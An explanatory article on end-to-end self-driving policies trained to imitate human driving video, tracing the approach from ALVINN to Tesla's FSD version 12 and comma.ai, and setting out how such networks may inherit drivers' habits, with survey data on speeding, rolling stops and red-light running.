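# End-to-end driving policies trained on human driving video, and the bad habits they may inherit

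## What it means to train a car on human driving

Some cars on public roads now drive using a neural network trained on recordings of people driving. The network learns from these recordings how to take a corner and when to give way, rather than following rules that engineers wrote. Human drivers also speed and roll through stop signs, and the network may learn those habits too. Outsiders have examined Tesla's system most closely, though several other developers work in a similar way.

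A programmer can write a rule that makes a car brake to a stop when it detects a stop sign, then wait until the way is clear. A car trained on human driving instead uses a network that has processed many recordings of drivers arriving at stop signs, and that predicts from camera images what those drivers would do next. The car will probably stop if most of them stopped, but if most slowed to walking pace, looked and went on, it will probably roll through. When the rule-based car runs a stop sign, an engineer can look for a faulty line of code or a missed detection, whereas the trained car may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

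A car's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In an end-to-end car, the policy is a trained network. Imitation learning trains a policy to do what recorded demonstrators did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers pair each recorded camera image with the driver's action at that moment, then adjust the network until its output for the image is close to that action. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to teach a network to label photographs, with the driver's action as the label. The training error measures only how far the network's output is from the driver's action. It doesn't account for traffic law, so where drivers rolled through a stop sign, a network that stops scores worse than one that rolls through. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy and suboptimal demonstrations among the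 structural limits of imitation learning, though "suboptimal" is broad enough to cover clumsy braking as well as lawbreaking.

Whether a car learns its behaviour by imitation is a separate question from how engineers divide up its driving software. In a modular system, one part detects lanes, signs and other road users (perception), another forecasts how those road users will move (prediction), and a third chooses the car's path (planning), which a controller carries out. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that each module has a clear technical objective, and engineers can tell fairly easily which one failed. But the links between modules are fragile. A perception module may score well on detecting objects and still leave out information the planner needs. End-to-end driving replaces the separate modules with one trained network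 that turns camera images into a planned path or control commands, with little or no hand-written driving code in between.

An end-to-end network can have distinct internal parts. Many current designs keep maps of the scene or lists of nearby objects, and Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training adjusts all of those parts for the final driving task. A modular system with a hand-written planner has code for stopping at stop signs that somebody can read and change, whereas an end-to-end policy's tendency to stop, or not to, is spread over the network's numerical weights, so there is no such code to read.

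### From ALVINN to NVIDIA's steering network

The idea is more than thirty years older than the current cars. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described a small network that steered a modified Chevy van using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. The network had a single hidden layer of 29 units and chose among 45 steering directions. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. This first version did not learn from human drivers, although people often cite ALVINN as the ancestor of cars that do. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, and the correct answer for each was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead.

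Pomerleau later used a human driver to train the network. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the desired output. After five minutes of this training, the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on new stretches of road.

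Pomerleau already worried about the quality of the driving. His program kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 of them in every cycle: the ten that the network already reproduced best, and five chosen at random. Without the random replacements, the store would have filled up with the driver's momentary steering errors, which the network could not fit. This is a sensible guard against occasional errors, but it would do little against a habit, which is consistent and therefore easy to learn.

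NVIDIA revived the approach with far more data and computing power in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The researchers wanted to avoid building up a collection of "if, then, else" rules. They collected about 72 hours of driving from people who were asked to stay attentive but otherwise drive as they usually did. They then trained a network of some 250,000 parameters to reproduce the drivers' steering angles. Excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. It also steered for ten miles on a multi-lane highway without a human taking over.

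Bojarski and colleagues marked the centre of the lane by hand in their simulator because the human drivers did not always keep to it. They tested the network against that centre but had trained it largely on the drivers' steering, so it had learned from the drivers even where they strayed. This hardly mattered in 2016, because the network controlled only the steering. It could have picked up a tendency to hug one side of the lane, but it could not speed or roll through a stop sign without control of the pedals.

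A driving policy also needs route information, because the same image of a junction may call for a left turn, a right turn or neither. According to Guan and colleagues, researchers addressed this by giving the network a navigation command as a further input, which made learned driving more suitable for city streets.

### Tesla's change from version 11 to version 12

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold for years as Full Self-Driving (FSD), began as a modular system. Neural networks handled perception, and programmers wrote much of the rest. The biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in Greenspun (2023), gives examples of the written rules: stop at a red light, go at a green one, and do not cross a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. Tesla's release notes for version 11, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, still describe the video networks and the planner as separate.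 In December 2022, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff pitched Musk an alternative. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, he called it "like ChatGPT, but for cars" and proposed that Tesla gather data on how real drivers had acted in complex situations and train a network to mimic them.

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed the result in public on 25 August 2023, when he drove around Palo Alto for 45 minutes in a Model S running an unreleased build of FSD Beta version 12 and streamed the drive live. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, rode with him. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* reports that, as the car passed a cyclist, Musk said no code made it leave room and that it was "just doing what people do". He added that "there is no line of code that says stop at a stop sign". He also said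 that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had basically none of them.

At one intersection on the same drive, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted marker without stopping. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports both the roll and the conversation about stop signs. Elluswamy said that 0.5% of people actually stop, citing data that Tesla had analysed. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk had just guessed 5%, and the 0.5% refers to drivers who stop completely at all stop signs, which is a different measure. Musk also said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

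The "no line of code" claim came from a chief executive promoting an unreleased product, and viewers of a video stream could not check it. Tesla's written statements are more guarded. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024) quotes the release notes from January 2024, when version 12 reached customers outside the company. They describe a single end-to-end network "trained on millions of video clips" that replaced over 300,000 lines of C++, but only in the software for city streets. In its results for the last quarter of 2023, which appear in Shacknews' *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2023 earnings results and conference call transcript*, the company wrote that version 12 used AI to influence the steering, pedals and indicators "instead of hard-coding every driving behavior". This wording leaves open whether some behaviours are still hard-coded.

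The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Even if no code mentioned stop signs, Tesla had by Musk's own account trained the network to stop more than the human drivers it learned from. Engineers can instruct a network through their choice of training data, without writing the instruction in code.

Until the autumn of 2024, FSD used separate software on highways, with explicitly coded controls. Version 12.5.6.3 extended the end-to-end network to highways that November, but only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes end-to-end neural networks for highway driving*. The version number and the type of road therefore both matter when an incident is used as evidence. A Tesla that sped on a highway in the spring of 2024 was running explicitly coded controls, so its speeding is almost no evidence about imitation.

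### Other developers, and who is responsible for the driving

Other companies besides Tesla use this approach. The British firm Wayve builds its system on end-to-end AI and, according to its announcement (Wayve, 2026), began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026. The Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto added end-to-end networks to their driver-assistance systems in 2024. NVIDIA now supplies driving software to carmakers, and comma.ai, a small American company, sells a device that adds learned driver assistance to other makers' cars. Waymo, whose driverless robotaxis carry passengers, uses the approach only partly, since its trained networks are part of a larger system with detailed maps and additional sensors.

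These products differ in who is responsible for the driving. Under supervised driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, a person sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and must be ready to take over. That person is the driver, in law and in practice. In driverless operation no one in the car has that job. The FSD that Tesla sells to car owners is supervised, and Electrek quotes Tesla's website as warning that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". European regulators had objected to the name because it suggests otherwise, according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026), and in October 2026 Tesla began calling the system Assisted Driving there. In the United States it remains FSD (Supervised).

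A ride service can be supervised too. Wayve's London cars keep a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, and Uber and Wayve started with authorisation for 15 vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Tesla also runs cars with no driver, and InsideEVs listed the company's driverless Cybercab as available in Dallas in November 2026. When an owner's supervised Tesla makes a rolling stop, the person watching could have braked, but a Cybercab has no such person.

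### Three sources of a violation

A violation here means any breach of traffic law, dangerous or not. A violation by a car with a learned policy may be an inherited habit, a designed violation or a fault.

An inherited habit is a violation that the policy commits because the drivers it copied committed it in similar situations. People roll through stop signs, and Tesla trained the version 12 network on human driving, so the car's roll through the stop sign in Palo Alto is a good candidate. It is not proven, since a car that misjudged the position of the line might have looked much the same on a pixelated video stream. If Tesla had already trained that build to stop, the roll was either a remnant of the habit or a sign that the correction had failed.

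A designed violation is one that engineers chose to permit, through code, a setting or a training target. Tesla's earlier FSD Beta software included a deliberate rolling-stop function, which the company removed in a 2022 recall. To a bystander, a car using that function would look the same as the one in Palo Alto. But somebody at Tesla decided to include the function and could reverse that decision, whereas the Palo Alto car's rolling stop, if it was a habit of the network, didn't require anyone to choose it.

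A fault comes from the system's own error, such as a misread sign. The Palo Alto drive probably includes an example of this too. About twenty minutes in, the car was waiting at a red light in the lane for going straight on. When the arrow for the left-turn lane went green, the car lurched forward towards the vehicles turning across its path, until Musk braked (404 Media, *Elon Musk Shows Self-Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic*). People do run red lights, but setting off into turning traffic on another lane's arrow is hardly a common habit. Most probably the network had matched the green arrow to the wrong lane. Later customer versions have also entered junctions on red. In a 2025 investigation notice, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, recorded cases in which FSD apparently came to a complete stop and then proceeded, several of them at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland.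 That cluster fits a misreading of the junction's signals better than a general habit of drivers.

The right repair depends on the cause. After the lurch in Palo Alto, Musk said that Tesla would improve version 12 by training it on more video of people driving properly in that situation. This is a reasonable plan for a fault, since most drivers wait for their own light and more examples of them should help the network read the signals. The same plan could fail at a stop sign because, if Elluswamy's figure is even roughly right, most of the added video of ordinary drivers would show them rolling through.

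## How recorded driving becomes a driving policy

Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, described how recorded driving reaches the company's training set in a workshop talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Tesla's cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving (per day, according to Teslarati), which Elluswamy said was more than the company could ever store. Tesla therefore leaves most of it unused, and the network can pick up a driver's habits only from the clips that are selected for training.

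### Which clips Tesla keeps

Engineers can set a trigger for a recording, such as hard braking, or run a small neural network that detects one kind of scene. They can also keep the moments when the driving model's prediction differed from what happened. Elluswamy's examples came from manual driving, when people encountered something rare. Running a driving model in the background while a person drives is called shadow mode, and Xu and colleagues list it among the standard sources of training data.

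Searching for disagreements could bring bad habits into the training set. Suppose the current network would stop fully at a stop sign, but the owner, driving by hand, rolls through it. The clip qualifies because the driver did not do what the network predicted. If it enters the training set unaltered, it makes the network more likely to roll through stop signs. Elluswamy did not say whether Tesla screens out such clips. He spoke of extracting data of "the right quality", and Musk said in 2023, according to Kothari, that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, but neither man said what makes a clip good.

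Academic advice on choosing clips leaves the same gap. Xu and colleagues propose scoring each scenario by a weighted sum of its physical risk, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing training data. None of these terms measures the driver's conduct. A rolling stop on an empty street would score low on risk, while one in front of a pedestrian would score high, which would make it more likely to be selected.

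Elluswamy said the network takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the route, the car's speed and other measurements of its motion. He did not list what a car uploads once a clip qualifies, but a useful clip needs these inputs and must continue past the moment of interest, because the training label comes from what the car did next.

### How the driver's later path becomes the label

In a clip of a driver approaching a stop sign, the video up to a chosen moment is the input, and the path the car followed afterwards is the label. Tesla has not published the exact form of its labels, but *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi et al., 2025) documents an open version of this step in a system built at the French car-parts maker Valeo. The label in that system is the car's position at six points over the next three seconds. A computer reads these positions from the recorded motion, so nobody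 has to watch the video. Shifting the chosen moment by a fraction of a second produces another example from the same clip.

Suppose the driver crosses the stop line at two metres per second, a little faster than walking pace. The six positions in the label then lie one to six metres beyond the line. A network that outputs the same roll has no error, while one that outputs a full stop at the line is wrong by one metre at the first point and six at the last, or 3.5 metres on average. That is a large error by the field's standards. The best of five paths from Bartoccioni and colleagues' largest model was off by about half a metre on average in one of their test sets.

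This is why a clip can act as an instruction without anyone having labelled it as good driving. Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar (2022), in *SelfD*, write the usual training objective as

minimise over θ the average of L(y, f_θ(x)),

where x is the observation, y the path the driver took, f_θ(x) the path that a network with weights θ produces, and L a measure of the distance between the two paths. Traffic law appears nowhere in it, so every clip in the set counts as a demonstration unless somebody removes it, gives it less weight or changes its label. Researchers routinely call the people in such recordings "experts", but the word often means no more than that they were driving.

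In Tesla's case, f_θ(x) is much smaller than x. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of video from all the cameras is about two billion tokens, the units of a network's input, and that the network must reduce these to roughly two, the next steering and the next acceleration. He repeated the figures in June 2026, adding that they were illustrative and not the exact configuration (Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*). The network can also output the positions of objects, traffic signs and lights, or an explanation in plain language. These outputs help engineers find errors, and training on them can help the network drive. But a network may correctly identify a stop sign and still roll through it, because it learns acceleration from a separate label, which the driver supplied.

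### comma.ai's documented alternative

A network trained to copy recorded paths makes small steering errors, which take the car to positions the human drivers rarely occupied. The network has few examples to follow there, so it makes larger errors. This weakness is well known, and comma.ai has published its remedy in much more detail than Tesla has. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) starts from up to 400,000 one-minute segments of driving, about 6,700 hours. Each segment contains video and the car's position and orientation, which a filter estimates from satellite positioning and the camera images. The policy outputs a desired turning curvature and acceleration.

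The researchers first train a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from the earlier images and the car's movements. The policy can then drive inside this generated video. When it makes a mistake, it leaves the recorded path, and the recording doesn't show what a human would do from the new position. The researchers therefore give a second output of the world model one second of what the human driver saw and did a few seconds later in the same segment. This output plans a path from the policy's current position to where the human ended up. The planned path, converted into curvature and acceleration, becomes the label for the policy at that moment.

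Goff and colleagues compared policies trained with and without this procedure. A policy trained only on the recordings passed 5 of 24 simulated tests of settling into a lane and 8 of 20 tests of completing a lane change. A policy trained in the world model passed all 24 lane-settling tests and 19 of the 20 lane-change tests. The policy trained only on the recordings stayed closer to the recorded human paths, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.394. Closeness to the recordings was a poor guide to how well a policy drove in these tests.

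The procedure corrects the policy's own errors but not the driver's habits. Every recovery leads back to what the recorded driver did, so if the driver rolled through a junction, the policy is trained to do the same. The lane tests also use human driving as the standard, so a car passes if it settles where a human driver would, which may not be the centre of the lane. In the version that comma.ai tried with 500 users over about two months, however, the learned policy only steered. A conventional cruise control handled the speed, so the learned policy did not cause any speeding or rolling stops in those cars.

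### Testing a new version

Elluswamy, too, warned that a network trained on drivers' data can match recordings very well and still drive badly. Most randomly chosen clips show dull motorway driving, so Tesla assembles a test set that covers rarer situations, which he called very tedious work. Tesla also tests new networks in its own simulator, which is trained on the same recordings as the driving policy. The policy takes the state of the road and outputs an action, while the simulator takes the past state and an action and outputs the next state as video from eight cameras at once. When connected in a loop, the two networks can run for minutes without a real car.

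Tesla uses the simulator to rerun old failures. In one case from the 2026 talk, the car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Engineers replayed the clip with newer software and checked that the car now gave the pedestrian more room. They can also alter a scene, for instance by making a car in the next lane cut in.

Such a library tests only for failures that somebody has added to it. Drivers who roll through stop signs themselves are unlikely to intervene when the car does so, and Tesla may never add these rolls as failures unless it looks for them. Elluswamy did not mention traffic law among the tests or say what a version has to pass before release. Neither talk identifies the version of FSD it describes. Elluswamy said the software was running on 1.3 million vehicles by June 2026, so a habit that the tests missed would spread widely.

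### Video without recorded controls

Tesla and comma.ai know how their cars moved because the cars recorded it, but most driving video has no such record. The largest public collection, OpenDV, assembled from YouTube in 2024, has more than 1,700 hours of front-camera footage from 244 cities in 40 countries, but no record of the cars' speeds. To train a policy on the behaviour in such footage, engineers have to work out the car's motion from the video.

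Software finds the same points in two successive frames, such as the corner of a window or the edge of a road marking, and calculates how the camera must have turned and moved for those points to shift as they did. It repeats this for each following pair of frames and joins the small movements into a path. Each frame's label is the path the camera follows over the next few seconds. Researchers call it a pseudo-label because a program inferred it and no instrument measured it.

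Distance is difficult to recover because a single camera cannot distinguish a short movement past nearby objects from a long movement past distant ones, and driving straight ahead gives few sideways shifts to help tell them apart. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) solves this by matching dashcam frames to street-level photographs whose positions are known. On a set of drives with measured paths, the method failed on more than half of the scenes without these photographs, and where it succeeded, distances were typically out by a factor of 1.57. With the photographs, it reconstructed every scene and got distances almost exactly right. If the error were left uncorrected, the speeds would be wrong by the same factor, and a policy trained on them could learn to drive faster or slower than the recorded drivers did.

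Ghosh and colleagues recovered 4,244 scenes of drivers passing through roadworks in 17 American cities, about 35 hours in all. They trained an existing end-to-end planner on 3,732 of the scenes and tested it on the other 512. Its average error over a four-second path fell from 1.39 metres to 0.81, so the planner learned from dashcam video that had no recorded steering angles. In one scene, the driver crosses a double yellow line to get through the works, which may well have been the right thing to do there. An unjustified crossing would have produced the same kind of training label. The researchers' evidence that the driving was good is that every driver finished the route without an incident, but most drivers who roll through a stop sign also avoid an incident.

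Pseudo-labels can also come from an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes the frames before and after a movement and outputs the action between them. *Video PreTraining* (2022) made the method well known with the computer game Minecraft. The researchers trained such a model on a small amount of play with recorded key presses, used it to label a vast amount of internet video, and then trained a policy to copy the inferred actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which describes this work, warns that inferred actions are wrong most often in unusual situations, where good labels matter most. Common driving habits should be labelled more reliably, since any sample of labelled driving contains many examples of them. Accuracy still limits which habits the labels can capture. A network that Goff and colleagues trained to read motion from images misjudged forward speed by 0.46 metres per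 second on average. With errors of that size, a very slow creep over the line could pass for a full stop, but a roll at two metres per second probably could not.

Action-conditioned pretraining, or ACO, applied inverse dynamics to YouTube driving videos in the same year. According to *Policy Pre-training for Autonomous Driving via Self-supervised Geometric Modeling* (2023), ACO inferred a steering label for each frame and used the labels to teach an image network which scenes call for similar steering. Engineers then trained a driving policy on top of that network with other data. Because ACO inferred only steering, it is very unlikely to have passed on a habit that depends on speed.

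SelfD (2022) also used YouTube videos, but did not copy the filmed drivers' behaviour. Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar downloaded 100 hours of driving, found that motion inferred from it was too noisy to use, and noted that the driving itself might be unsafe. So they first trained a policy on a small dataset with measured paths and had it label the YouTube frames, producing several paths for each frame under different assumed speeds and turn commands. They then trained a new network on these labels and finished training it on the measured data. Performance rose by up to 24% on standard tests. The videos supplied streets, weather and camera angles, but the behaviour came from the starting policy, so any habit in the result would come from the drivers in the small dataset.

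### Learning from the other cars in view

A driving video also shows how other drivers behave. *Learning by Watching* (Zhang and Ohn-Bar, 2021) uses these drivers as demonstrators. The method estimates how the scene would look from another car's position, infers what that car's driver did, and adds the view and the action to the training data as if that car had carried the camera. Guan and colleagues report that a related method, *Learning From All Vehicles*, trains on the paths of every vehicle the recording car observed. Both methods give a policy many more manoeuvres to learn from, including ones the recording driver never performed.

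Training on the inferred behaviour of surrounding vehicles also brings in drivers whom nobody selected. A company can hire careful people to drive its recording cars, or accept clips only from customers with good records, but it cannot choose the other drivers those cars film. If a careful driver waits at a stop sign while three cars roll through on the cross street, the policy is trained on one lawful example and three unlawful ones. Zhang and Ohn-Bar call the inferred behaviour of these other drivers "expert actions". Elluswamy's two talks do not describe training Tesla's policy in this way.

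### Predicting video is different from copying actions

OpenDV contains 1,700 hours of driving video, with no steering or speed inferred from it. The collection was built for GenAD, a model that learns by predicting how driving video continues. If most of the footage shows the view creeping forward at stop signs, a network trained this way may well learn to predict that. But the network outputs only images, and it needs further training before it can control a car. Whether the habit can affect how the car drives depends on that training.

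Bartoccioni and colleagues used separate stages for learning from video and learning to drive. They first trained a video model of up to 1.2 billion parameters on OpenDV, then refined it on a mix of OpenDV and two research datasets with measured paths, nuPlan and nuScenes. To make it drive, they added a smaller network and trained it to copy the drivers in the research datasets, about 100 hours in total. Because those drivers supplied all the actions, the YouTube drivers in OpenDV could affect the policy only indirectly, through the features the video model had learned to extract. The researchers did not test for such an effect.

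Bartoccioni and colleagues found that training on more data could make the car less safe. In simulated encounters with an oncoming car, the smallest model crashed in 44% of runs when trained on the least data and in 50% when trained on the most, although the additional data kept it closer to its given route. They suspect that the larger training runs taught the models to follow a path too rigidly. The largest model also seldom came to a complete stop, even with a stationary bus in the road. This may be a failure to react rather than a habit learned from drivers, who generally stop for buses.

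In newer systems, prediction and copying overlap. Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, trained a model on about two million OpenDV samples. An existing network calculated the camera's movements from whole clips, and the new model had to predict them from the first few frames alone. The training target therefore included the filmed driver's movements over the next second or so, which amounts to copying the driver's path. However, the researchers used the model only as a source of features and trained a separate planner on measured driving. On NAVSIM, a common test that uses recorded scenes, the planner scored 81.4 out of 100 when trained on a tenth of the measured examples and 85.2 when trained on all of them. The score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, safety margins, comfort and progress. It has no component for stop signs, and a rolling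 stop on an empty road might slightly raise the progress component.

The separation disappears when the predicted video determines the action. *ReSim* (2025) trained a video model partly on four million OpenDV clips and, according to *IDOL* (2026), used an inverse dynamics model to turn predicted video into a path that a car could follow. If the video model predicts a car rolling through the junction, the inverse model produces a path that does the same. A habit of YouTube drivers could then affect how the car drives, even though nobody had labelled their actions. *DriveWAM* (2026) generates the future video and the car's path together, and scored 90.1 on NAVSIM with a single front camera. On another test it beat both Valeo's model and Alpamayo-1.5, which had trained on roughly 80,000 hours of data. A joint model like this still uses recorded paths as labels, so it can pass on a habit as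 directly as ordinary behaviour cloning does.

A simulator such as Tesla's differs because it receives the car's action as an input. It has to predict what happens if the car rolls through a junction, and for this a recording of a bad driver is as informative as one of a good driver, perhaps more so. Elluswamy said that for the simulator, "any kind of driving is good enough". Simulators can also generate video of driving that was never recorded. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SimVTA* that a recording shows only the path the driver took. If the driver rolled through a junction, there is no video of a full stop. They generate the missing video for alternative paths that score well on a driving reward, and train the model on those as well. Whether those paths would include a full stop depends on whether the reward counts it.

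## Which violations the recordings contain

A network that copies ordinary drivers can learn only the habits those drivers have. Tesla does not publish its recordings, so the best evidence of what they contain is researchers' counts of violations at the roadside and in public datasets. The data on speeding are good, but the data on stop signs are patchy and those on red lights are poor.

### How often drivers exceed the limit

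The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) uses 2024 data from automatic traffic counters. The department chooses sites where drivers are free to pick their speed, away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, and it expects less speeding on the road network as a whole. NHTSA's *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018) covers about 720 US sites in the summer of 2015. The surveyors put sensors on the surface of ordinary roads for 24 hours and used roadside radar on limited-access highways. They treated a vehicle as free-flowing if it was more than five seconds behind the one ahead.

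| Type of road | Over the limit | Over by more than 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 20 mph sites (England only) | 76% | 10% |
| Britain, 30 mph roads | 43% | 4% |
| Britain, single carriageways with a 60 mph limit | 9% | 1% |
| Britain, motorways | 44% | 7% |
| US, limited-access highways | 70.1% | 20.3% |
| US, major arterial roads | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| US, minor arterial and collector roads | 60.3% | 18.6% |

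The comparison is rough because the British figures are for cars, while the American ones are for all vehicles and are nine years older. Even so, an American recording seems much more likely to show a driver well over the limit. Cars on British single carriageways averaged 51 mph, so the 60 mph limit seldom constrained them, and the low rate of speeding there is weak evidence that drivers obey limits. The 76% at 20 mph sites probably overstates how common speeding is on such roads, because the few counters there tend to be on through routes rather than quiet residential streets.

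On Britain's 30 mph roads, 42% of cars exceeded the limit by day and 56% between evening and early morning. The rate reached 70% at 5 a.m., according to Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT*. The Department for Transport suggests that lighter traffic at night gives drivers more opportunity to speed, but NHTSA found that time of day had little effect on American speeds. The amount of speeding in a recording may also depend on its age, as the British rate on 30 mph roads fell from 51% in 2018 to 43% in 2024.

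Driver surveys measure the share of people who admit to ever speeding, which could be high even if few cars were speeding at any given moment. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73% of people in the state report speeding at least occasionally on its main highways.

### How often drivers stop at stop signs

Stop-sign violation rates are hard to interpret without a definition of stopping. The strictest measurements come from inside the car. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) analysed 7,470 approaches to rural junctions in six American states, recorded by instruments in volunteers' cars. It classified each approach by the car's lowest speed within five metres of the sign or the stop line. About 0 mph was a full stop, braking to less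 than about 5 mph was a rolling stop, and anything faster was a nonstop. A car that slowed only to two metres per second (4.5 mph) would just count as a rolling stop.

Most other studies rely on an observer's judgement. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, classifies drivers as fully compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, using video if possible and otherwise watching from the street. An observer can't reliably tell a very slow creep from a standstill, so counts by eye probably include as full stops some cases where a wheel sensor would show the car still moving.

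For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, journalists filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions over five hours. About 24% of the drivers stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled and 5.5% did not stop at all. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* found that nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. The cycling group and a camera company, Obvio.AI, used AI to analyse half-hour recordings from 196 sites, 37 of them counted as stop-sign junctions. Both argue for camera enforcement, and they looked for sites where residents had raised safety concerns, so driving there may be worse than average. The Colorado rate is still much lower than the Connecticut one. Differences in definitions and traffic may each explain part of the gap.

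In a New Zealand study, 68% of drivers stopped when they had obvious conflicting traffic, but only 17% did when they had none, according to Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior*. The American in-car recordings show a similar pattern. InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) reports that at rural T-junctions, a driver was 55.53 times more likely to make a full or rolling stop if a vehicle was on the major road. The corresponding figures were 7.60 at all-way stops and 2.22 at two-way stops. These are presumably odds ratios, since a probability can rise 55-fold only if it starts below 2%. They also combine full and rolling stops, so they show what makes drivers slow down but not what makes them stop completely.

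In the same recordings, drivers who had exceeded the speed limit on the approach were roughly twice as likely to drive through without stopping. Street lighting at T-junctions made a full or rolling stop 2.32 times more likely. *Stopping Behavior of Drivers at Stop-Controlled Intersections* links complete stops to factors including the time of day, the driver's age, the number of passengers and whether police were within a block.

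Road design affects both whether and where drivers stop. *Driver stopping behavior at stop-controlled intersections with sightline limitations* describes three filmed T-junctions. Drivers were more likely to stop at the two where buildings blocked the view, but they reached their lowest speed further past the stop line. Some of these drivers may have stopped completely but still broken the law, because they stopped past the line, where they could see.

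Drivers also copy one another's violations. At stop signs in New Zealand, drivers were significantly less likely to stop if the car in front had not stopped, but a car that did stop had no effect on the driver behind. Andrew Gilbey, a researcher quoted in Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern*, thinks this suggests the choice is conscious, because drivers who mimicked automatically would copy good behaviour too.

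None of these counts is close to Elluswamy's statement that 0.5% of people stop. The figures may still be compatible if, as Notebookcheck reported, his refers to drivers who stop completely at every sign. If each driver had a 24% chance of stopping fully at any sign, as in Connecticut, the chance of four full stops in a row would be 0.24⁴, or about 0.3%. Real drivers are more consistent from sign to sign, so the true figure would be higher, but very few would stop fully at every sign over a long period.

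### How often drivers run red lights

The most detailed counts come from China, where researchers filmed junctions with drones and compared each vehicle's position with the state of the lights. *SinD 2.0* (2026) reports red-light running rates for motor vehicles of 18.06% at one site in Chongqing and 14.04% at another, the two highest in the collection. It counts a violation when a vehicle crosses the stop line or enters the junction in the wrong phase of the lights.

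The earlier *SIND* (2022) dataset takes its definition of a red-light violation from Chinese traffic law. If the light turns red after a car's front wheels have crossed the line, the car commits a violation when its rear wheels also cross and it continues through the junction. The researchers exclude right turns because drivers in China may legally make them at any time.

*No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) ran an automatic traffic-law monitor on 20 minutes of the SIND recordings. Its statistics contain only yellow-light violations, although it also shows a car from the same 20 minutes crossing the line on red. Reported rates range from almost nothing to 18%, depending on the junction and the method, so there is no sound basis for applying a Chinese rate to Tesla's mostly American recordings.

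### Formal-rule audits of driving datasets

A researcher can also write a traffic rule as a formula and test every recorded car against it. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, did this for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six American cities. They scored speed as

min(1, speed limit ÷ actual speed),

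so a car at or below the limit scores 1 and a car doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone scores 0.75. To exclude parked cars and traffic jams, they dropped every car below 80% of the limit.

Drivers kept strictly to the limit more than 60% of the time. Very few scored below 0.75, which means 33% above the limit by Bogdoll and colleagues' formula, although they describe it as 25%. Drivers exceeded the limit almost 40% of the time, which is close to the British figure for 30 mph roads and lower than NHTSA's figure for any type of American road. These results suggest that ordinary speeding is common in a dataset widely used for research, while extreme speeding is rare.

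Results for following distance depend heavily on the rule chosen. Bogdoll and colleagues used the American recommendation of three seconds and found that a little over half of drivers always kept it. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll instead calculated the distance a driver needs to stop safely if the car ahead brakes, with one second to react. In recordings of merging traffic from the INTERACTION dataset, drivers were too close about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China, and roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The researchers found many more violations than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including the reaction time.

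*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies a third threshold to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Its formula is tuned to match a German rule of thumb, under which the safe gap in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour. The paper uses the formula to find pairs of cars that came too close, as test cases for dangerous scenarios. At 100 km/h the German rule requires 50 metres and the three-second rule requires 83, so a driver 60 metres behind another car would pass an audit based on the German rule but fail one based on the three-second rule.

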